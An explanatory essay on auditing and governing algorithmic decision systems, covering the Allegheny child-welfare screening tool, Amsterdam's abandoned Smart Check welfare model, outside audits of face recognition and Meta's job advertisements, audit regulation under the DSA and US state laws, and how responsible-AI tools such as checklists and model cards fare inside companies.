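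For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which created a natural test of the staff's judgement. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff showed this caution even though, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), call screeners had received minimal information about how the tool worked. In that research, the screeners also considered the tool unreliable and made a game of working out its behaviour.

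The best evidence on scores of this kind comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool. *Better Together* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, reports that giving workers the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the trial also found fewer hospital admissions for child injuries. That result is especially valuable because it does not depend on the agency's judgement of who needed help. But another agency might use its score differently, so the trial cannot establish what happened in Allegheny County.

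### Did the evaluation make the tool respectable?

In a press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), Allegheny County described the Stanford results as showing better accuracy and smaller racial disparities. The tool's developers gave the same summary in CSDA's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation* (2019). Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had been more cautious, reporting a "modest positive effect on some screening outcomes" and no large or consistent differences by race. The racial gap in their main accuracy measure did narrow, from 8.0 points to 1.1, because investigations of white children led to action more often while the figure for Black children hardly changed.

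The Ada Lovelace Institute reports a concern that the evaluation gave such tools legitimacy and so encouraged their spread in children's services. This is plausible but hard to prove. By 2021, 26 American states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to an ACLU survey, but they may have had reasons unrelated to the evaluation.

The campaign group NCCPR (2019) objected when a commentator cited the Stanford results in the tool's favour. It argued that if county records confuse poverty with neglect, predictions based on them will too, and it adopted the writer Virginia Eubanks's phrase "poverty profiling". Gerchick and colleagues argued in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2023) that apparently technical choices, such as using jail records, had built values into the tool. A before-and-after study cannot answer these criticisms, because it compares two periods in which the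 same agency judged the same kinds of families.

In the county's defence, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that it planned the evaluation before the launch and awarded the contract by competition. The county also published unflattering results. These choices suggest that it wanted more than approval.

The question of whether to score families at all was open only briefly. Two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, analysed the ethics of the tool before its launch, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). The county wrote a response and the developers went ahead, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). By then the county was already looking for evaluators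 to find out whether the tool improved on the old procedure, which it could do even if both were unacceptable.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam had strong reasons for caution. A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or their children, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. The city had begun designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers did this job, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

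Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Amsterdam's welfare AI project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their account, published in June 2025, appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept the city from handing over applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The figures therefore depend on the city's honesty, and officials could not exactly reproduce all of their own earlier results.

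The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city completed data protection and human rights assessments and sought advice from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved.

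City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its comments, they cut the number of characteristics and dropped age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city carried on with the experiment, and the council's role had reached only the consultation level of Arnstein's ladder.

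### A bias test and a repair

The city's first bias test used real applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
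| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city had chosen the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

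Developers then *reweighted* the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose past investigators found errors in 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones. The developer multiplies each non-Western case with an error by 0.83 and each one without by 1.25, and swaps these weights for Western cases. Both groups then have a weighted error rate of 50%, and the model is less likely to associate errors with characteristics that non-Western applicants share.

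The repair worked in the next test, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. The model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the two groups now differed more in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, the same kind of conflict that arose over COMPAS. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants overall could conceal unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular districts.

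### What the live pilot showed

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners.

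Lighthouse Reports can explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the city had probably set the cut-off score for a flag too low. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance may have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 108 of the men and 132 of the women, the rate for women would be 22% higher. But a model that treated both alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. The city also could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applicants because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers,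 it would have known whether the model or the mix of applicants had changed.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project manager had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

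The bias test revealed the first model's discrimination before it could hurt anyone. This qualifies fairness researcher Hilde Weerts's remark, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that people can really establish discrimination only after it has occurred. The second bias test did not detect the problems that the live pilot revealed, and the outside advisers had approved the project before either test. The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

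Only the Participation Council and a few critics such as de Zwart asked whether Smart Check should exist. The city responded by changing the design. Elected city councillors learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin, and one, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking them to vote. Because the model failed by the city's own standards, nobody had to decide whether a fair and accurate one would have been acceptable. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

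Amsterdam's caseworkers have gone back to screening applications, even though the city had found bias against women and Dutch people in their work. The city promised a report on that bias, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

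## External scrutiny: who may look, and at what

Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers for bias, but the city decides when anyone else sees the report. An organisation that assesses itself chooses what to test, how to count the results and whether to publish them. IBM's response to *Gender Shades* shows how much the method of counting can change the results. In 2018 the company released a new version of its face analysis software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Outside researchers who tested the new version found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, which probably left out many of the faces that were hard to classify.

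*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives other reasons for an outside check. Companies mostly assess what regulators and customers ask about, so a firm that sells software to the police may pay little attention to the people being policed. Staff also tend to choose problems that are easy to measure. Critics accused HireVue of this when it publicised its work on fairness but said less about whether its hiring tests worked. Managers can also suppress bad news, as Facebook reportedly did with its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Raji and colleagues still value internal assessment but don't think anyone should rely on it alone.

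### Five kinds of outsider

The people who might check a company's work from outside differ in what they can see and what they can do about it:

| Outsider | Access | Legal exposure | Funding | Power to force change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Usually what any user or customer can see | High if they break a site's terms of service | Universities, grants, sometimes the companies | Publicity |
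| Journalists | The same, plus leaks and public records | High, including claims of defamation | Readers, advertisers, donors | Publicity |
| Campaign groups | The same as researchers | High | Donations, foundations | Publicity, complaints and lawsuits |
| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Low if they keep to the contract | The company they audit | Little, unless a law depends on their verdict |
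| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Low | Mostly public money | Orders and fines |

The people most free to criticise a company tend to have the least access to its systems, and they also face legal risks. Facebook told New York University researchers to stop studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed campaign groups that had investigated it.

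Public authorities have stronger powers but may not know what to examine. NIST tested face recognition software for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after *Gender Shades* was published. The US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on manufacturers' own tests of medical AI. Both authorities could have investigated further, and an outsider with fewer powers might have prompted them to.

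### What each level of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by how far the auditor can see into and around a system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also separate the training data from the finished model. Applied to the program that ranks job applications, the main levels are:

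| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Scores for any applications she submits | That the program treats certain applications differently | Why it does so, and what happens to applications she did not try |
| Some internal signals ("grey-box") | For example, the probabilities behind a score | How close a decision was | Most of the program's reasoning |
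| Full internal workings ("white-box") | Every number the program has learned, and the ability to retrain a copy | Which changes most easily make it fail, and what information it holds about applicants | What the developers knew or intended |
| Training data | The past applications it learned from | Who is missing or wrongly labelled | How the finished program behaves |
| Company documents | Design decisions, code, internal test results | What the developers tested, knew and decided | Whether the program matches the documents |

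An auditor who sees only a program's outputs can prove that it has a fault but not that it has none. Suppose she describes each job applicant by twenty yes-or-no traits, such as having a career break or a driving licence, which gives just over a million combinations. She might submit 10,000 applications, find no penalty for career breaks, and miss one that applies only to people who have also worked part-time. A developer who learns which applications she plans to use could also adjust the program to pass, much as Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to pass emissions tests.

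An auditor with full access can search for faults more efficiently. She can calculate how a small change in each part of the input would alter the score, then follow the changes that do the most damage. She can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against tailoring than a few hundred even-handed answers. The methods are still imperfect, and an auditor who finds nothing may have used too weak a tool.

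An auditor who finds few women in the past applications in the training data has reason for concern but no proof of how the program treats women, because developers can train many different models on the same data. A company's documents can show what it chose to do. Around 2017, Facebook began to give emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when it ranked posts. Its data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Outsiders might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but they would not have known why Facebook promoted them or what its staff knew.

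Cen and Alur consider output testing the minimum for a meaningful audit because it gives direct evidence about the system people face. An auditor can also repeat the same test on competing products, or after a developer redesigns one. Casper and colleagues stress how much such tests miss, and Cen and Alur agree that auditors often need more. How much more they need depends on the claim they are examining. Without seeing a program's code, a campaign group can show that it scores two matched applicants differently, but a provider that claims its program never discriminates should expect to let auditors inspect far more.

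### Testing the same companies again

Outside testers can sometimes get companies to fix their products. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 on the same photographs of members of parliament, and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the original study had not named.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
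|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The researchers had sent the results to the three original companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press coverage. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. All three systems improved most for darker-skinned women, and their overall error rates also fell, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy for other people.

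Publicity is the most likely explanation. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and each of the three companies knew that its competitors had the same problem to fix. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they might have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers had not given their photographs to any company, but the published description was detailed enough for a company to assemble a similar set and tune its software to it.

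The companies' repair was also narrow. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person, a different task from classifying gender. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM collected a more varied set of faces from the photo site Flickr without asking the people pictured. Fixing the fault that had embarrassed the companies was useful, but it does not make face recognition acceptable.

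### Facebook's job advertisements before two equality bodies

Global Witness tested Facebook's job advertisements with only a customer's access. It used real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with wording and pictures that favoured neither sex, according to Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. It found much the same split between men and women in Britain as in France, and similar patterns in four other countries, including the Netherlands. Campaign groups in France and the Netherlands filed complaints.

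The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the Dutch case on 18 February 2025, in Opinion 2025-17. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, an account by the complainants' lawyers, sets out the reasoning. The Institute found that showing job advertisements is a service, so equal treatment law covers it. Global Witness's results created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta had to disprove but did not. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it found.

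The complainants did not need to see inside the algorithm. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta accepted that gender data could play a part in the algorithm, but did not show that this had no stereotyping effect. Cen and Alur compare audits to trials, in which the party that wants to overturn a presumption has to provide the evidence. Dutch law had moved that burden to Meta, so the company's secrecy worked against it. Lawmakers could apply the same rule elsewhere, so that a rejected applicant who showed an unexplained gap in a ranking program's results would not need to explain it.

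France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, finding that Facebook's system treated users differently by gender and that this was indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Neither body can force Meta to comply. According to a government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), over three quarters of the Dutch Institute's findings of discrimination lead organisations to take measures. However, Meta does not appear to have announced any change to its European job advertising in response to either ruling. In the United States, the Justice Department could take the company to court over housing advertisements, and Meta settled by agreeing to build a new system for delivering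 them.

### When the client pays the auditor

Companies may prefer to hire an auditor rather than wait for an uninvited one. The closest precedent is financial auditing, in which a company chooses and pays the firm that checks its accounts. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron. Its fear of losing a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and set standards for them.

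An auditor can become too lenient without taking a bribe. Raji and colleagues cite evidence from several industries:

- Financial auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later.
- Car owners tended to stop using emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars, which gave the stations a reason to pass them.
- In nearly 17,000 inspections of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before.

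The best evidence for a remedy comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India. Some industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. Others received an auditor chosen at random and paid from a central fund. The independent auditors reported pollution more accurately, and the plants they audited polluted less. The researchers also had some of the auditors' readings checked, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

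Changing auditors regularly is a less certain remedy, because a new auditor may be less biased but also knows less about the client. That lack of knowledge would matter for AI, where an auditor might need months to understand a large platform's data.

These problems have already appeared in AI auditing. Pymetrics helped decide what its auditors would ask, and HireVue controlled how the public heard about its audit. The comparison with finance is imperfect, though, because accountants have had generations to agree on what counts as profit, while AI auditors still disagree about which error rates matter. Investors also read financial audits closely because they can lose money. Job applicants have as much reason to want a reliable audit of a program that ranks them, but unlike investors, they can't respond to a bad audit by selling shares.

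### What a working system of audits would need

Drawing on these lessons, Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board that would accredit AI auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and discipline those who broke them. Ideally, the board or a regulator would choose the auditor, or pay the auditor from a central fund. Accreditation would be open to journalists, law firms and campaign groups as well as academics, because academics may prefer new questions to ones that matter to the people affected.

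Accredited auditors would have a right to supervised access to whatever their task required. Clear questions would keep the task manageable. An auditor could spend years investigating whether a system is biased, but if asked whether an advertising system breaks the Fair Housing Act, she would know which groups and decisions to examine.

A national incident reporting system would collect complaints about AI and help regulators decide what to audit. Doctors and patients already report suspected side effects of medicines this way. But residents of poor and minority areas complain less about problems such as damaged streets, and New York City's complaints system has missed most rejected applicants. A regulator that relied on complaints alone would miss many of the people it most needed to protect, so companies would also have to disclose which systems they use.

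After the audit, the auditor would enter the report in a register. Regulators could read the full report, and the public could see at least a summary. Auditors would also repeat their tests later. Facebook had promised to stop discrimination in housing and job advertisements, but repeated outside tests showed that the discrimination continued. Publication does not always have to be immediate. The American board that oversees financial auditors keeps some of its criticisms private if the audit firm fixes the faults within twelve months, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly.

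The evidence for these proposals comes mostly from other fields, including restaurants, nursing homes and factories. Raji and colleagues also reviewed each feature separately, though the features probably depend on one another. For example, an independent auditor can't find much without access, and an auditor who fears losing the client may stay silent even with full access.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

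The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services adopted in 2022, contains several of these ideas. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules first applied in August 2023. Each company must have an independent auditor check, at least once a year, whether it is meeting its duties under the Act. If the auditor finds fault, the company has a month to set out what it will do or explain why it will not act. It must later publish the audit report, with confidential parts removed if necessary. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

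The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the audit's result, restricting the auditor's other work for the client and requiring a new auditor after ten consecutive years. These rules would have prohibited some of Arthur Andersen's arrangements with Enron, but an auditor who hopes to keep a client for ten years still has a reason to please it.

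Researchers have two routes to data. Since 29 October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national authority for a platform's internal data to study risks such as discrimination or threats to elections. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. Through the second route, qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can access data already public on the platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of research.

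Campaign groups can also use the Act in court. The largest platforms must offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta offered one, but it was hard to find, and the app switched back to the profiled feed after the user closed the app. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025).

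Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). Anyone with a phone could have seen the original fault. A court could order a remedy, which is why Bits of Freedom succeeded where the complainants about job advertisements had failed. However, the DSA would not help an applicant rejected by an employer's ranking program, because that program is not an online platform.

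### American states start to regulate AI auditors

In 2026 three American states passed laws on independent AI audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls California's the first such standards in the country. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by a campaign group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills, describes what the laws do:

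- **California.** Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or carry out an AI audit.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 requires developers of the most capable AI models to have an independent audit every year. It includes rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The developers must also publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and update it annually.
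- **Virginia.** HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

As described here, California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require any company to hire one, despite CBS News's headline. California laws passed in 2026 normally take effect on 1 January 2027 unless the legislature sets another date, but auditors can't follow the new standards until the working groups have written them. Illinois imposes a firmer duty, but only on the largest developers, so it probably wouldn't cover a small firm that sells a program for ranking job applications.

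If officials interpret "AI audit" broadly, a newspaper or university might have to join the register before testing a company's product without its consent. Raji and colleagues wanted accreditation to give more kinds of outsider access, so California would do better to apply its ban only to people who sell audits or carry out those that a law requires. The term "third-party" can also mislead, because an auditor whom a developer hires under the Illinois law is what Costanza-Chock and colleagues call a second-party auditor, however strict the rules on her independence.

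### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies object that outsiders could leak a model or reveal trade secrets. The danger is real, especially for the most capable models, because a thief could remove their safeguards. Google also told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code. Google had a point, since testing a system's outputs is useful, but the examples above show how much those tests miss.

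Casper and colleagues propose ways for companies to supervise auditors' access instead of refusing it. An auditor can run her tests on the company's computers and receive the results without being able to copy the model. She can develop the tests on a mock version of the model, which the company then replaces with the real one. For the most sensitive work, she can visit a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can forbid her to disclose secrets or work for a competitor. Companies already trust employees with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly recruit them.

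When a company supervises an audit by running the tests itself, it can see what the auditor is looking for and could block an awkward request by calling it a security risk. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which someone else settles such disputes. It would also help if the auditor kept some test cases secret until running them.

The objection about cost is stronger for small firms. Listed American companies spent an average of $2.2 million each to meet the financial reporting rules that followed Enron, according to research that Raji and colleagues cite. A start-up could not afford that. Lawmakers can limit the burden by exempting small firms, as the DSA and the Illinois law largely do, or by asking narrower questions. But a small firm's program can still rank thousands of people, and an output test costs far less than a full inspection. The provider of a ranking program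 also has little reason to refuse an output test for security reasons, since its customers already see the scores.

Uninvited researchers need legal protection more than a contract. In 2020 a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of service for research is not in itself a crime under the main American anti-hacking law, but a company can still sue for breach of contract. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could define when auditors should be safe from liability. The standards would protect an auditor who kept people's data safe and stuck to her stated purpose, but she would lose her accreditation if she sold her findings to a competitor. A legislature could offer the same protection to unaccredited researchers who follow the same rules. Without it, a researcher who finds discrimination in a company's product may have to ask her university's lawyers whether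 she can safely publish her findings.

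## How the tools fare inside organisations

Outsiders can expose a fault in a product, but the company's own staff have to fix it. Staff also do most of the preventive work, which companies usually call *responsible AI*. Since about 2019, social scientists have interviewed and observed them to find out what happens when they have to use the tools before a launch date.

### What 161 studies found

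*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of AI practitioners in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The team found the studies by searching research databases and following citations, and left out papers that proposed a tool without studying anyone who might use it. Two of the researchers took notes on the studies, and the team sorted the notes into themes. All nine researchers had published studies of this kind themselves, and five work at Microsoft Research.

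The newer studies describe more organised work than the older ones:

| | Earlier studies, mostly before 2022 | Studies since about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers thought fairness had nothing to do with their work | Developers outside responsible-AI roles can often explain why it matters |
| Roles | Individual advocates | Dedicated engineers, designers and policy staff |
| Fairness testing | Often none, or only after a public complaint | Routine at some companies, sometimes from the planning stage |
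| Documentation | Frequently missing | More standardised, and part of some employees' performance targets |
| Toolkits | Many participants first met them through the research | In daily use at some companies, often adapted |

Some of this contrast may come from whom the researchers recruited, since later studies could interview specialists whose jobs had not existed before. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

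The priority companies give this work has changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, old and new, report that companies rank it below other AI development. Teams are short of staff and get too little time before a launch to do more than a superficial check, and start-ups struggle most. More than 120 studies also report that even people assigned to the work lack the training for it, and over 100 find the available guidance too abstract to apply, a complaint Morley and colleagues made in 2019.

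These numbers count the studies that report a problem, not the companies that have it. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average. A frustrated employee may blame managers for a decision that the managers would explain differently. Only two studies used controlled experiments, so there is little evidence on whether a particular tool changes a product. Only nine included participants from Asia. The review gives two figures for the share with American participants, about 80% and 38%, but the United States is the most represented country under both.

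### Toolkits, checklists and model cards

The tools practitioners use every day are simpler than the assessments and audits that laws require. A *toolkit* is a collection of tools and instructions, often free software. For example, an engineer can use Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360 to compare a ranking program's selection and error rates for female and male applicants. A *checklist* sets out questions or tasks for each stage of a project.

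A *model card* is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended use, test results and known limits. The card for the ranking program might say that the provider trained the program on call-centre staff and tested it on very few applicants over sixty. An employer who reads this would know to be careful about using the program to choose managers.

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined what designers of AI ethics toolkits assume about their users. From 57 candidates, they chose 27 toolkits that practitioners seemed likely to use, 16 of them from technology companies. Several designers called fairness a social as well as a technical problem and urged teams to involve the people affected, but they mostly supplied technical help for individual engineers and data scientists. Few explained how to find the people affected or what an engineer should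 do if a manager overruled her. Only one of the 27 toolkits clearly set out any moral theories.

Suppose an engineer uses a toolkit and finds that the ranking program misses qualified women. The toolkit may offer her a way to retrain the model. But if the head of sales has promised the program to a customer by Monday, the toolkit won't help unless the engineer has the authority to delay delivery or can quickly reach someone who does.

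Wong, Madaio and Merrill studied the texts of the toolkits and did not watch anyone use them. Their search dates from 2021, but a later and larger survey found a similar imbalance. Portegies, Hajri and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI ethics*, analysed 87 ethical tools and found that most took a technical or sociotechnical approach, few considered society more broadly, and many relied on organisations to assess themselves. Exceptions include the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, one of the 27 that Wong and colleagues studied, which gives community groups questions to put to officials and vendors.

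### A checklist designed with its users

Pilots have used checklists for decades, sometimes badly. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that crews skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to how their crews worked.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, tried to avoid this mistake by designing a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews and a draft covering six stages, from first idea to maintenance after launch. In workshops, participants marked the items they wanted to change and those that would be easy or hard to carry out. The researchers revised the draft, then showed a second round of participants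 storyboards of the checklist in use, some with bad outcomes.

Most of the resulting items call for a discussion. One is for the team to examine its plans for possible harms to different groups and compare those harms with the expected benefits. Another is to seek the views of people from those groups, which most participants thought important but hard to do with the resources they had.

The checklist contains no pass marks. Some participants had feared it would, because teams could meet a numerical target without making the system fairer. Others worried that any checklist would encourage people to tick boxes and assume they had finished. Most participants still wanted one, because raising a problem without a formal procedure made them unpopular. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". If the checklist required teams to ask about problems, nobody would have to volunteer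 to raise them.

Madaio and colleagues had not tested the checklist in real projects when they published it. A later paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, examines how practitioners adapt it. According to Deng and colleagues' review, data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into their existing routines. Such changes can make a checklist more relevant, but a team could also use them to remove awkward questions.

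### Deleting the sex column and other misuses

Practitioners who have a fairness tool may still misuse it. In one study in the review, participants tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring the column that recorded each person's sex. They apparently reasoned that a program cannot discriminate by a trait it is not given.

The ranking program shows why this fails. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and 30 of the men and 120 of the women have a gap between jobs. The program does not know anyone's sex. It advances half of the applicants without a gap and a tenth of those with one:

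- Men: half of 570 plus a tenth of 30 is 288, a selection rate of 48%.
- Women: half of 280 plus a tenth of 120 is 152, a selection rate of 38%.

The impact ratio is 0.38/0.48 = 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. If the provider has also deleted sex from its test records, nobody can calculate the ratio. As with home addresses, the provider can leave sex out of the score and still keep the column for testing.

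A second misuse is to run every fairness measure in a toolkit and pick the ones that make the model look good. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners applied all the available measures without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In the earlier example of error rates, a provider could truthfully report that the ranking program advanced unqualified men and women at almost the same rate, but omit that it rejected qualified women more often than qualified men.

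Tools that explain a model's decisions have similar problems. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted the tools' charts without fully understanding them and used them to explain away suspicious results. Researchers were still reporting such mistakes in 2025.

Many of the studies recommend training, which would help. But *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) cites earlier research suggesting that practitioners may misuse or ignore tools that do not fit their work routines and their employer's incentives. For example, an engineer who knows why a flattering measure is misleading may still report it if her bonus depends on the launch.

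### Ethics staff without authority

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) traced these incentives to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley. They interviewed 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at large technology companies, mostly as part of their jobs, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. The first belief is that technology companies hire the most capable people, so their employees can be trusted to judge ethical questions too. Companies that believe this aim ethics codes and training at individual engineers, and can blame individuals when something goes wrong. The second is that every problem has a technical solution, which leads companies to look for a checklist or software package that will settle ethical questions permanently. The third is that the market limits what companies can do about ethics, so a safeguard must not cost much or help a competitor.

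Ethics staff often work within these beliefs so that colleagues will cooperate. Metcalf and colleagues warn that the resulting procedures may give only an illusion of completion. They compare this danger to the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, engineers and managers at NASA followed reasonable-looking risk procedures while gradually coming to treat warning signs as normal.

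The three beliefs are broad enough to fit almost any failure, but *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) identifies more specific obstacles. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to these workers until the workers' advice threatened a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics workers usually could not order changes, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product".

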